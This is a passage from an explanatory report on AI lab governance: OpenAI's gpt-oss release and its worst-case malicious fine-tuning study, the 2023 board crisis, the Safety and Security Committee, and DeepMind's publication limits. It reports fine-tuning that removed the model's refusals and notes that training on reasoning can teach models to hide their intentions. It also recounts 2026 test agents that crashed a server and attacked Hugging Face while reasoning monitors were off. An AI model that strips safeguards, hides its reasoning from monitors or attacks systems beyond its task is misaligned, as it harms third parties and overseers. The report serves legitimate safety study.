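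Ruiz and Patel point out in *OpenAI's open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai* that OpenAI kept this arrangement for its leading models for the next five years. On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed the board about releasing a weaker model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, that people could run on their own computers. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in Musk's lawsuit. Altman wanted to act "before Stability or someone else does", and told the directors that a release would help discourage others from publishing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. OpenAI did not release a model of that kind until 2025, so the email is evidence of how Altman saw openness, not of why OpenAI released gpt-oss. It does show that open weights can also serve a company's interest in weakening its competitors.

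### The return to open weights

By early 2025 Chinese companies were publishing strong open-weight models. In a public question session that Willison (2025) quoted on 2 February, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing weights. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that the issue was not its highest priority. At the end of March OpenAI announced that it would release an open-weight model within months. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, gave a commercial reason, saying that customers wanted to adapt models to special tasks, run them on their own machines and keep full control of their data (Willison, 2025).

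OpenAI postponed the release more than once. In July it did so indefinitely because of safety concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas because it could not take the weights back once they were out.

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August. The larger model runs on a single data-centre chip and the smaller one on a good laptop. Altman told Fortune (2025) that he wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible".

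While OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, other companies published open models that lowered the marginal risk of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for harm generally did better than R1 on dangerous biology. Then two other Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do.

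### Training a model to do its worst

Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, so a company that tests only the version it publishes may miss the dangers of retrained versions. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, therefore played the role of an attacker, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, strong training software and more than a million dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

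OpenAI first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to almost zero, with little or no loss of general ability. OpenAI also trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology and one in hacking. It trained the biology version with access to a web browser, and the hacking version on competition problems in which players break into deliberately vulnerable programs. OpenAI did not release these versions.

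The key test was whether either version reached "High", a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had recently treated ChatGPT agent, a closed product, as High in biology. The framework commits the company to safeguards for highly capable models, but OpenAI could not enforce those safeguards on a model whose weights it had published.

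Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model, because the company had already judged o3 to be below High. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. It did about as well as o3 on four tests from SecureBio. The fine-tuned model could answer difficult written questions about biology, but it remained worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

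The fine-tuned version of gpt-oss was generally more capable in biology than existing open models, by small margins on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological ability of open models. They had not fine-tuned the rival models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models and overestimated what gpt-oss added.

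The extra training made little difference to hacking ability. The fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level problems, and neither could complete any of five simulated network attacks without help. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals had no effect. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a good approach too early. Wallace and colleagues compared the hacking results only with o3's, so they did not measure how gpt-oss compared with other open models at hacking.

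This was a much harder test than any OpenAI ran on GPT-2. Middlebury had fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but nobody had tried to find the most harm a well-funded attacker could get from it. The result is still a lower bound, because Wallace and colleagues used small training sets and fairly simple tools. They acknowledged that an attacker might gain more by teaching the model the dangerous material OpenAI had filtered out. Published weights also stay available as methods for getting more out of them improve. The finding on hacking predates the stronger open models AISI tested in 2026.

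The margin in biology was also thin. OpenAI argued that o3 was below the High threshold and that gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, so gpt-oss was below the threshold too. If OpenAI was wrong about o3, it was probably wrong about gpt-oss as well.

### What outside reviewers changed

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They received an early draft of the study, confidential details of the training data, and an hour to question the researchers. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked urgent.

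The most useful changes concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. According to METR (2025), this test mattered because the closed model o3 had already passed the expert level on OpenAI's three other biology tests, but not on this one. A flaw in ProtocolQA could therefore have changed the result, and an earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected the test and ran every model again. It also trained the biology version on more examples of faulty procedures and introduced a new test, built from procedures that experts had used and that are not available online. All the models, including o3, fell short of the expert threshold on the new test too.

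The reviewers got OpenAI to state more clearly what resources it assumed an attacker would have, and to separate tasks the model refused from tasks it couldn't do. Without that separation, a model could look harmless because refusals had lowered its score.

METR's main unresolved complaint was about the threshold for rating a model High. It had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it reached its verdicts through "a holistic process". After METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had set numerical thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had set them. Outsiders can therefore check how gpt-oss scored, but not whether OpenAI applied its own thresholds.

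OpenAI had also limited METR to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests and were feasible within 14 working days. It did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It also left out the possibility that a richer company, perhaps a biology start-up, might retrain the model for honest purposes and publish a more dangerous version. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft and published versions of the study, and said that its conclusions had not changed.

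### What outsiders gained

Outsiders can run and alter gpt-oss, and they can also read its reasoning in full. OpenAI chose not to train that reasoning to look acceptable, because earlier research had found that such training could teach a model to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. This helps outsiders study monitorability, the extent to which people can tell what a model is doing, chiefly by reading its written reasoning.

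In October 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models adapted from gpt-oss that judge whether content breaks a written policy the user supplies. A website can therefore run its own moderation without sending its users' messages to OpenAI. Some people also wanted a stronger general model. *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a thread on the company's forum, includes a detailed proposal for one that would learn from the closed GPT-5.5.

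### Who decided, and who could have objected

OpenAI's researchers and policy staff explained the GPT-2 decision in signed public posts. In the February announcement, they thanked Tasha McCauley, then a director of OpenAI, for comments on a draft, but the 2019 posts do not mention a board vote. The procedure for gpt-oss was more formal. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the malicious fine-tuning and concluded that the model had not reached High in biology or hacking. The model card does not say who then approved the release, or whether it was considered by the board's Safety and Security Committee, which by 2025 had the power to halt releases.

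No one outside OpenAI had the power to stop or delay publication in either case. OpenAI chose the gpt-oss reviewers itself, and both they and the university partners of 2019 depended on the company for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who got early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it if they published unflattering results.

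Outsiders had more time to object to the release of GPT-2 than to that of gpt-oss. GPT-2's staged release gave them nine months to study smaller versions, publish criticism and build copies before OpenAI committed to releasing the full model. With gpt-oss, OpenAI published the weights together with the study it offered as evidence that they were safe enough to publish. METR and the other reviewers could correct the study beforehand, but everyone else saw it when it was too late to withdraw the model.

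## OpenAI's board in 2023 and the safety committee that followed

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then agreed five days later to take him back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board as part of the deal. OpenAI has since given a committee of directors the power to halt a model's release, and in 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California made that power a condition of the company's restructuring.

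### What the directors controlled and what they knew

Formally, the board was very powerful, because the nonprofit still controlled the capped-profit company. Microsoft had no board seat. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the Musk trial for The Verge, noted that Microsoft had supplied more than 90 per cent of OpenAI's initial investment but had a right to approve only some transactions.

By late 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. Any four members could dismiss the chief executive.

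The directors did not run the company, however, and depended on its executives to tell them what it was doing. In video testimony at the Musk trial, McCauley said she had thought the structure could resist pressure from investors. But she said it needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed, and "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

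Toner's best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She said on a podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the board beforehand and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in *The Economist* that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This reasonably answers the charge that OpenAI released a dangerous new capability without asking. But OpenAI's own researchers had warned in 2019 that a simple public interface could make misuse easier, and directors who heard about the launch afterwards could not have raised that risk beforehand.

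### The disputed safety reviews

Toner also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. The main process was the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft that reviewed new models before release. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that Altman told directors in late 2022 that this body had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. A director also learned from an employee in a corridor that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint body's approval.

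Altman faced a similar accusation over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. Sutskever wrote in a memo to the independent directors that Altman had misrepresented to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, what the company lawyer Jason Kwon thought about sending the model through the review. McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about it.

Sutskever's evidence on this weakened under questioning. In sworn testimony in October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he got the story from Murati and had never asked Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

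At the trial, Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom the lawyers had hired as an expert on nonprofits, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that the lawyers' account was true, so his opinion is not evidence for it.

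### The quarrel over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises credible. One way is to make a sacrifice that a less sincere company would avoid. The paper's example from AI was Anthropic, which gave up an early lead by holding back its chatbot Claude until a rival had released something similar, so as not to speed up the race. *Decoding Intentions* credited OpenAI with publishing an account of GPT-4's risks, but noted that ChatGPT's launch had drawn far more attention and pushed competitors to hurry.

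Altman complained that Toner, as a director, should not have criticised the company in the paper while US regulators were investigating it. Toner defended the paper as academic work. She later said that Altman had responded by lying to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" and that he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave.

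If Toner had left without a replacement, OpenAI's employees would have held three of the five remaining seats. Even so, neither revenge by Toner nor a disagreement over the merits of caution fully explains Altman's dismissal. Sutskever had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), and he voted with Toner weeks after wanting her off the board.

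The independent directors had asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He sent it by self-deleting email and did not give Altman a copy, because he believed Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". The secrecy kept Altman from organising resistance, but it also kept him from correcting any errors.

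### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid" with it (quoted in Silicon UK). The board gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman. He could have kept his job but resigned the same day.

On Saturday staff and investors pressed for an explanation. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the cause was a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not wrongdoing or the company's safety practices. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

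On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, but the talks failed and the board appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. Nadella testified in 2026 that he had offered to create an AI project for the two men and any employees who left. He made the offer to keep OpenAI from collapsing and Microsoft from losing its investment, according to *Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026).

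On Monday employees published a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it. Sutskever signed three days after voting to dismiss Altman. He told the court that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported.

The parties settled late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither regained his board seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined him, with Taylor as chairman. The parties also agreed to an outside investigation. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

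### Why the dismissal did not last

The settlement did not require a finding that the directors had exceeded their powers. They could lawfully have refused to resign, but would have controlled a company with hardly any staff. The employees' letter said Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, and the board had nothing comparable to offer. Microsoft's offer made it easy for employees to leave together, so their threat to do so was credible.

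Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been arranging for staff to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Employees could have signed for money, out of loyalty or for the sake of safety, and the number of signatures doesn't measure how many had each motive. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own shares. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, said she had understood Altman's return to be the best way to stop the company from disintegrating.

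The directors also did little to win support. They had the memo but gave the people whose cooperation they needed only one phrase. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. At the trial he described the dismissal as a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Toner has said the secrecy was necessary because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had known. She may well have been right, but that doesn't explain why the board had so little to say once he had gone.

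Executives and Toner also disagreed about what the nonprofit was for. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying it would be consistent. Her position has some basis in the Charter, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful project that comes close to building AGI first, so the mission does not depend on the company's survival. But if OpenAI had collapsed in this case, most of the staff would have continued the work at Microsoft, whose directors had no such mission and where OpenAI's board had no say. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he did not think these qualified.

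The board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever recalled Anthropic expressing "excitement". The talks soon collapsed over practical obstacles. Sutskever also recalled that the other directors were much more supportive of the merger than he was and that Toner had suggested it. Toner called this false in a post that Marketing AI Institute quotes, writing that she had not arranged the call and that she disagreed with his recollection of the others' support.

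Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said he had wanted clarity from the board and a stable OpenAI. One of Musk's lawyers said Microsoft had been instrumental both in Altman's return and in choosing the new directors. Even if Microsoft demanded nothing, its offer to hire OpenAI's employees weakened the board, which had to compromise once the employees had somewhere else to go.

### The outside review and Altman's answer

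The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024 but not the report itself. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down and that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct did not require his removal. It also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's response. Altman then rejoined the board.

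According to the summary, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This is compatible with Toner and McCauley's complaints about safety reviews, which were mainly about honesty. They claimed that they could not rely on what Altman told them, not that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. A board in that position cannot judge whether any model is dangerous. Former directors gave much the same reason at the trial, citing concerns about Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight.

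According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Altman answered that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board". Taylor, testifying for OpenAI, described Altman's leadership more favourably. Musk lost the case because he had sued too late, so the court did not have to decide whom to believe.

### A power to reverse a release

In 2023 the directors' strongest means of control was to dismiss the chief executive, which was far too drastic for a dispute about one product. That December, OpenAI introduced a more limited power in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which left release decisions to the company's leadership but let the board reverse them. The framework also required the Safety Advisory Group to send its reports to the leadership and the board at the same time, so directors would no longer depend on the chief executive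 for the findings.

OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was one of its first members, so he helped review his own decisions. He left that September, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The new committee had the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

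### The conditions of the 2025 restructuring

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the company's effort to restructure to the dismissal. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company to change the plan. Under the final version, the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit kept control.

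The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out what OpenAI promised in return for the two states agreeing not to object.

| Matter | Who has the power | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing the company's directors | The nonprofit's board | Lasts while the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, Class N |
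| Halting the release of a model | The Safety and Security Committee | Applies even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release |
| Deciding safety and security questions | The company's directors and the committee | They may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns |
| Changing the mission or weakening the nonprofit's powers | The nonprofit's board | It must give California 21 days' written notice before consenting |

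The third condition is much stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. Its effect depends on what counts as a safety question, which OpenAI has not publicly defined. Suppose the directors have to choose between launching a model in June and testing it until September. They must ignore the revenue they would lose by waiting if they treat this as a safety decision, but they can consider it if they treat the choice as a matter of scheduling.

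The committee belongs to the nonprofit. Kolter may not be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives everything its directors receive. This would have only partly helped with the problem Toner described, because if executives withhold something from the company's directors, Kolter will not necessarily see it either. California also required a contract, which is not public, giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

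Almost all the directors sit on both boards, so when the nonprofit's board appoints or removes directors of the company, it is mostly deciding about its own members. Neither state gave outsiders a part in choosing the nonprofit's directors. California requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties. Both states wanted a second director, besides Kolter, who would serve only the nonprofit.

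Opponents of the restructuring disagreed about the value of its safeguards. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign against it, called the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

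### What the committee has done with its power

Kolter partly answered Weissman at the Musk trial in May 2026, when he testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign Hedley had helped organise, quoted this testimony in an audit of the restructuring and treated it as evidence that OpenAI had complied with the condition on halting releases.

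The testimony shows that the committee can slow a release, but Kolter did not say which models it delayed, for how long or why. There is no public record of it permanently stopping a release. The lack of resistance from OpenAI's executives could mean that they respect the committee, or that neither delay mattered much to them. Only a dispute over an important and profitable model would show which explanation is right.

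The committee's power over releases could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which grew out of internal training and tests. The committee's remit also covers development, and its approval right may extend to dangerous tests, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity by the agents linked it to a test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the fault and resumed its hacking tests three days later. The monitors that read a model's reasoning were not running on the tests involved. OpenAI has since put the committee in charge of overseeing its investigation.

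The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no staff assigned to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body whose committee can overrule the business on safety, and it suggests that he does not see oversight as the nonprofit's main job.

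By September 2026 OpenAI had not revised its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, although the framework calls for a review at least once a year. The framework also did not mention the committee's power to require safeguards or halt a model. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. It faces penalties under Californian law if it breaks this policy. Not For Private Gain considers the new policy weaker, partly because it largely applies to models that outsiders can use, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers internal deployment.

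In September 2026 the committee gained a member with more technical expertise, Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models from human feedback. He joined the nonprofit's board and, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He asked people to judge the company by behaviour that outsiders could verify.

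Christiano's appointment appears to meet Delaware's demand for a second director who serves only the nonprofit. But California's wording calls for one "current" director, besides Kolter, to serve only the nonprofit, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the agreement in October 2025. If California reads "current" strictly, one of the directors from that time would have to give up a seat on the company's board.

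### Who tells the committee that a model is dangerous

Part-time directors cannot test models themselves, so they depend on OpenAI's safety staff. Kolter told the court that about 200 people worked on safety, in separate teams for safeguards, alignment, model policy and other tasks. One of these, the Preparedness team, worked on the framework for severe risks.

OpenAI reorganised its safety work two months later. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Chen wanted safety staff to influence decisions about models and launches earlier and more directly. Critics said that a team inside the research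 organisation has less power to delay a product than one that reports separately.

Both points are plausible. People who work alongside a model's developers can find a fault months before a final review, when it is easier to fix. They may also find it harder to tell the committee that their own manager's project should not go ahead. OpenAI has not said publicly whether these people can take such a warning to Kolter without going through Glaese.

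In August, OpenAI disputed a *Financial Times* report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

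The two sides disagree mainly about what to call the arrangement. The *Financial Times* reported that senior people in existing teams now handled separate risks, and OpenAI's statement is consistent with that. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to work on self-improving AI systems. A specialist in biology may assess biological risks better from inside a team that builds models. But the committee also needs someone to combine the separate findings and say when a model has crossed a threshold. Jain is the obvious candidate, though OpenAI has not said this is her job.

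OpenAI had dissolved other safety teams before this. In May 2024 it broke up Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It closed AGI Readiness that October and Mission Alignment in February 2026. Campbell left after AGI Readiness closed because she saw no other post at OpenAI where she could do the same work. Kolter said other teams had taken over some of the research from Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

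The company can still act cautiously under the new arrangement. In August 2026 it slowed work on its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the model's hacking ability, but it did not say whether the committee, Altman or the research leadership made that decision.

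## Google DeepMind: publishing research under a parent company

OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss its chief executive, although the dismissal was reversed. The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, gave up that kind of power when they sold the company to Google in 2014. They spent years trying to regain some of it, but Google refused. Google still controls the laboratory, which became famous for publishing its research but is now much more selective about what it publishes.

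### The bid for independence

Google paid $400 million for DeepMind, according to Sifted, or $600 million, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid*. As part of the sale, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. They later wanted to leave Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), citing a book by Sebastian Mallaby, recounts that co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards a spin-out. Their lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years to let them go.

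The pledge would not have lasted long at the hardware costs OpenAI expected by 2017, so an independent DeepMind would probably have needed another rich backer, as OpenAI needed Microsoft.

DeepMind's leaders proposed several arrangements, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. They argued that such a structure was the right way to control powerful AI. Drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report, Singh (2021) writes in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives, who were not independent of the company, would instead review DeepMind's work.

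DeepMind kept considerable practical freedom for another two years. In April 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed Google, the company merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, builds Gemini, Google's main family of commercial models, so its researchers now work for the organisation that has to sell the results.

### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

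AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which largely determines what the protein does. DeepMind published the code and weights of AlphaFold 2 in 2021. It and a European research institute also released predicted structures for 200 million proteins, when experimenters had determined only about 200,000 structures of biological molecules. Other scientists adapted the code to design new proteins and predict how proteins fit together. More than two million researchers have used AlphaFold 2, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. AlphaFold 2 also won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

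AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include many drugs. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that DeepMind spun out in 2021 and that Hassabis also runs. *Nature* published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* on 8 May 2024 without the code. The paper offered pseudocode, which describes the program's steps but does not run on a computer.

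Outsiders could use the model only on a Google website, which was free and limited to non-commercial work. The site allowed ten predictions a day, later 20. At the original limit, testing 5,000 pairs of proteins would have taken 500 days. The site also accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so researchers could not use it to test a newly invented drug.

Roland Dunbrack, a biologist who reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature*, repeatedly asked for the code but did not get it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised version, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine. He then joined nine other scientists in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. In it, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues wrote that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that even then nobody could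 be sure it matched the original. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of May.

Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University pointed out that scientists had studied AlphaFold 2 itself to learn when it fails, and that they could not do the same with AlphaFold 3 without its weights. His group had retrained a copy of AlphaFold 2 on proteins containing only one kind of fold and found that it could still roughly predict another kind.

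*Nature* defended its decision in an editorial, arguing that most of the world's research is privately funded and never reaches a peer-reviewed journal, so journals should encourage companies to submit their work. This is a fair argument for publishing something rather than nothing, but it does not address AlQuraishi's complaint that the journal asks academics for code that it did not require from Google.

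### Biosecurity or drug sales

Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, gave another reason. She told Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024) that the journal weighs many factors when authors withhold code, "including the potential implications for biosecurity". She was describing the journal's general policy and did not say AlphaFold 3 was dangerous.

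*Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024), published the same day as the AlphaFold 3 paper, reported that Google DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts and compared the model with other available tools. It found no "material uplift in risk" over those tools and concluded that the company could safely release the model. A critic writing in Undark noted that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as a reason for limiting access.

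However, Griffin and colleagues were assessing a release through a website, where DeepMind could still screen users' requests. DeepMind planned a small trial of screening requests for dangerous biology, as practice for more powerful models.

The details of the restrictions are better evidence of motive, and commercial interest explains them much better than biosecurity does. A non-commercial licence prevents a pharmaceutical company from using the model without paying, but does nothing to stop a terrorist. The ban on new small molecules might have hindered somebody designing a poison, although Griffin and colleagues do not mention this as its purpose. It certainly hindered drug designers, at a time when Isomorphic was using AlphaFold 3 on its own drug projects and on projects with pharmaceutical partners.

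The company's response to the protest also suggests this. After more than 500 people signed the letter, researchers at DeepMind and Isomorphic promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. They did so on 11 November 2024. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told users of a molecular-modelling program that the code was for non-commercial use only and that scientists had to apply for the weights, which took two or three days. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes the release as inference code, meaning code for running a finished model. The application form let Google refuse people it distrusted, but a company seriously worried about releasing the weights would have wanted more protection.

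The scientists had no formal power over Google, but they prevailed, at least for academic users, because DeepMind wanted to be taken seriously as a scientific institution and depended on scientists like them for that recognition.

The protesters had less influence over the next system. On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced IsoDDE, a drug-design engine it described as more accurate than AlphaFold 3. The company kept the system to itself, and Scientific American reported that its 27-page technical report gave little insight into how to achieve similar results. Wankowicz and colleagues had conceded in 2024 that AlphaFold 3's level of disclosure would have suited an announcement on a company website. Isomorphic announced IsoDDE in roughly that way, so the protesters could not appeal to a journal.

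Outsiders have meanwhile been rebuilding AlphaFold 3. The OpenFold consortium has produced its own model, OpenFold3, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. The better such copies become, the less biological risk Google would add by lifting its remaining restrictions on AlphaFold 3. If Google keeps those restrictions anyway, that would be further evidence of a commercial motive.

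### The tighter review of papers

On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The report relied on seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals before publishing, and management could hold a paper back for up to six months or block it. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes this as a shift from the laboratory's tradition of open research towards selling AI.

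The embargo applied to work the company considered strategic. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* mentions papers containing sensitive information about Gemini. Researchers also said the company held back results showing its models performing worse than others, and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher who told the *Financial Times*, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use ...". Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on the design it described. A former researcher said the company had come to care more about products and less about publishing results for the public good. Google DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

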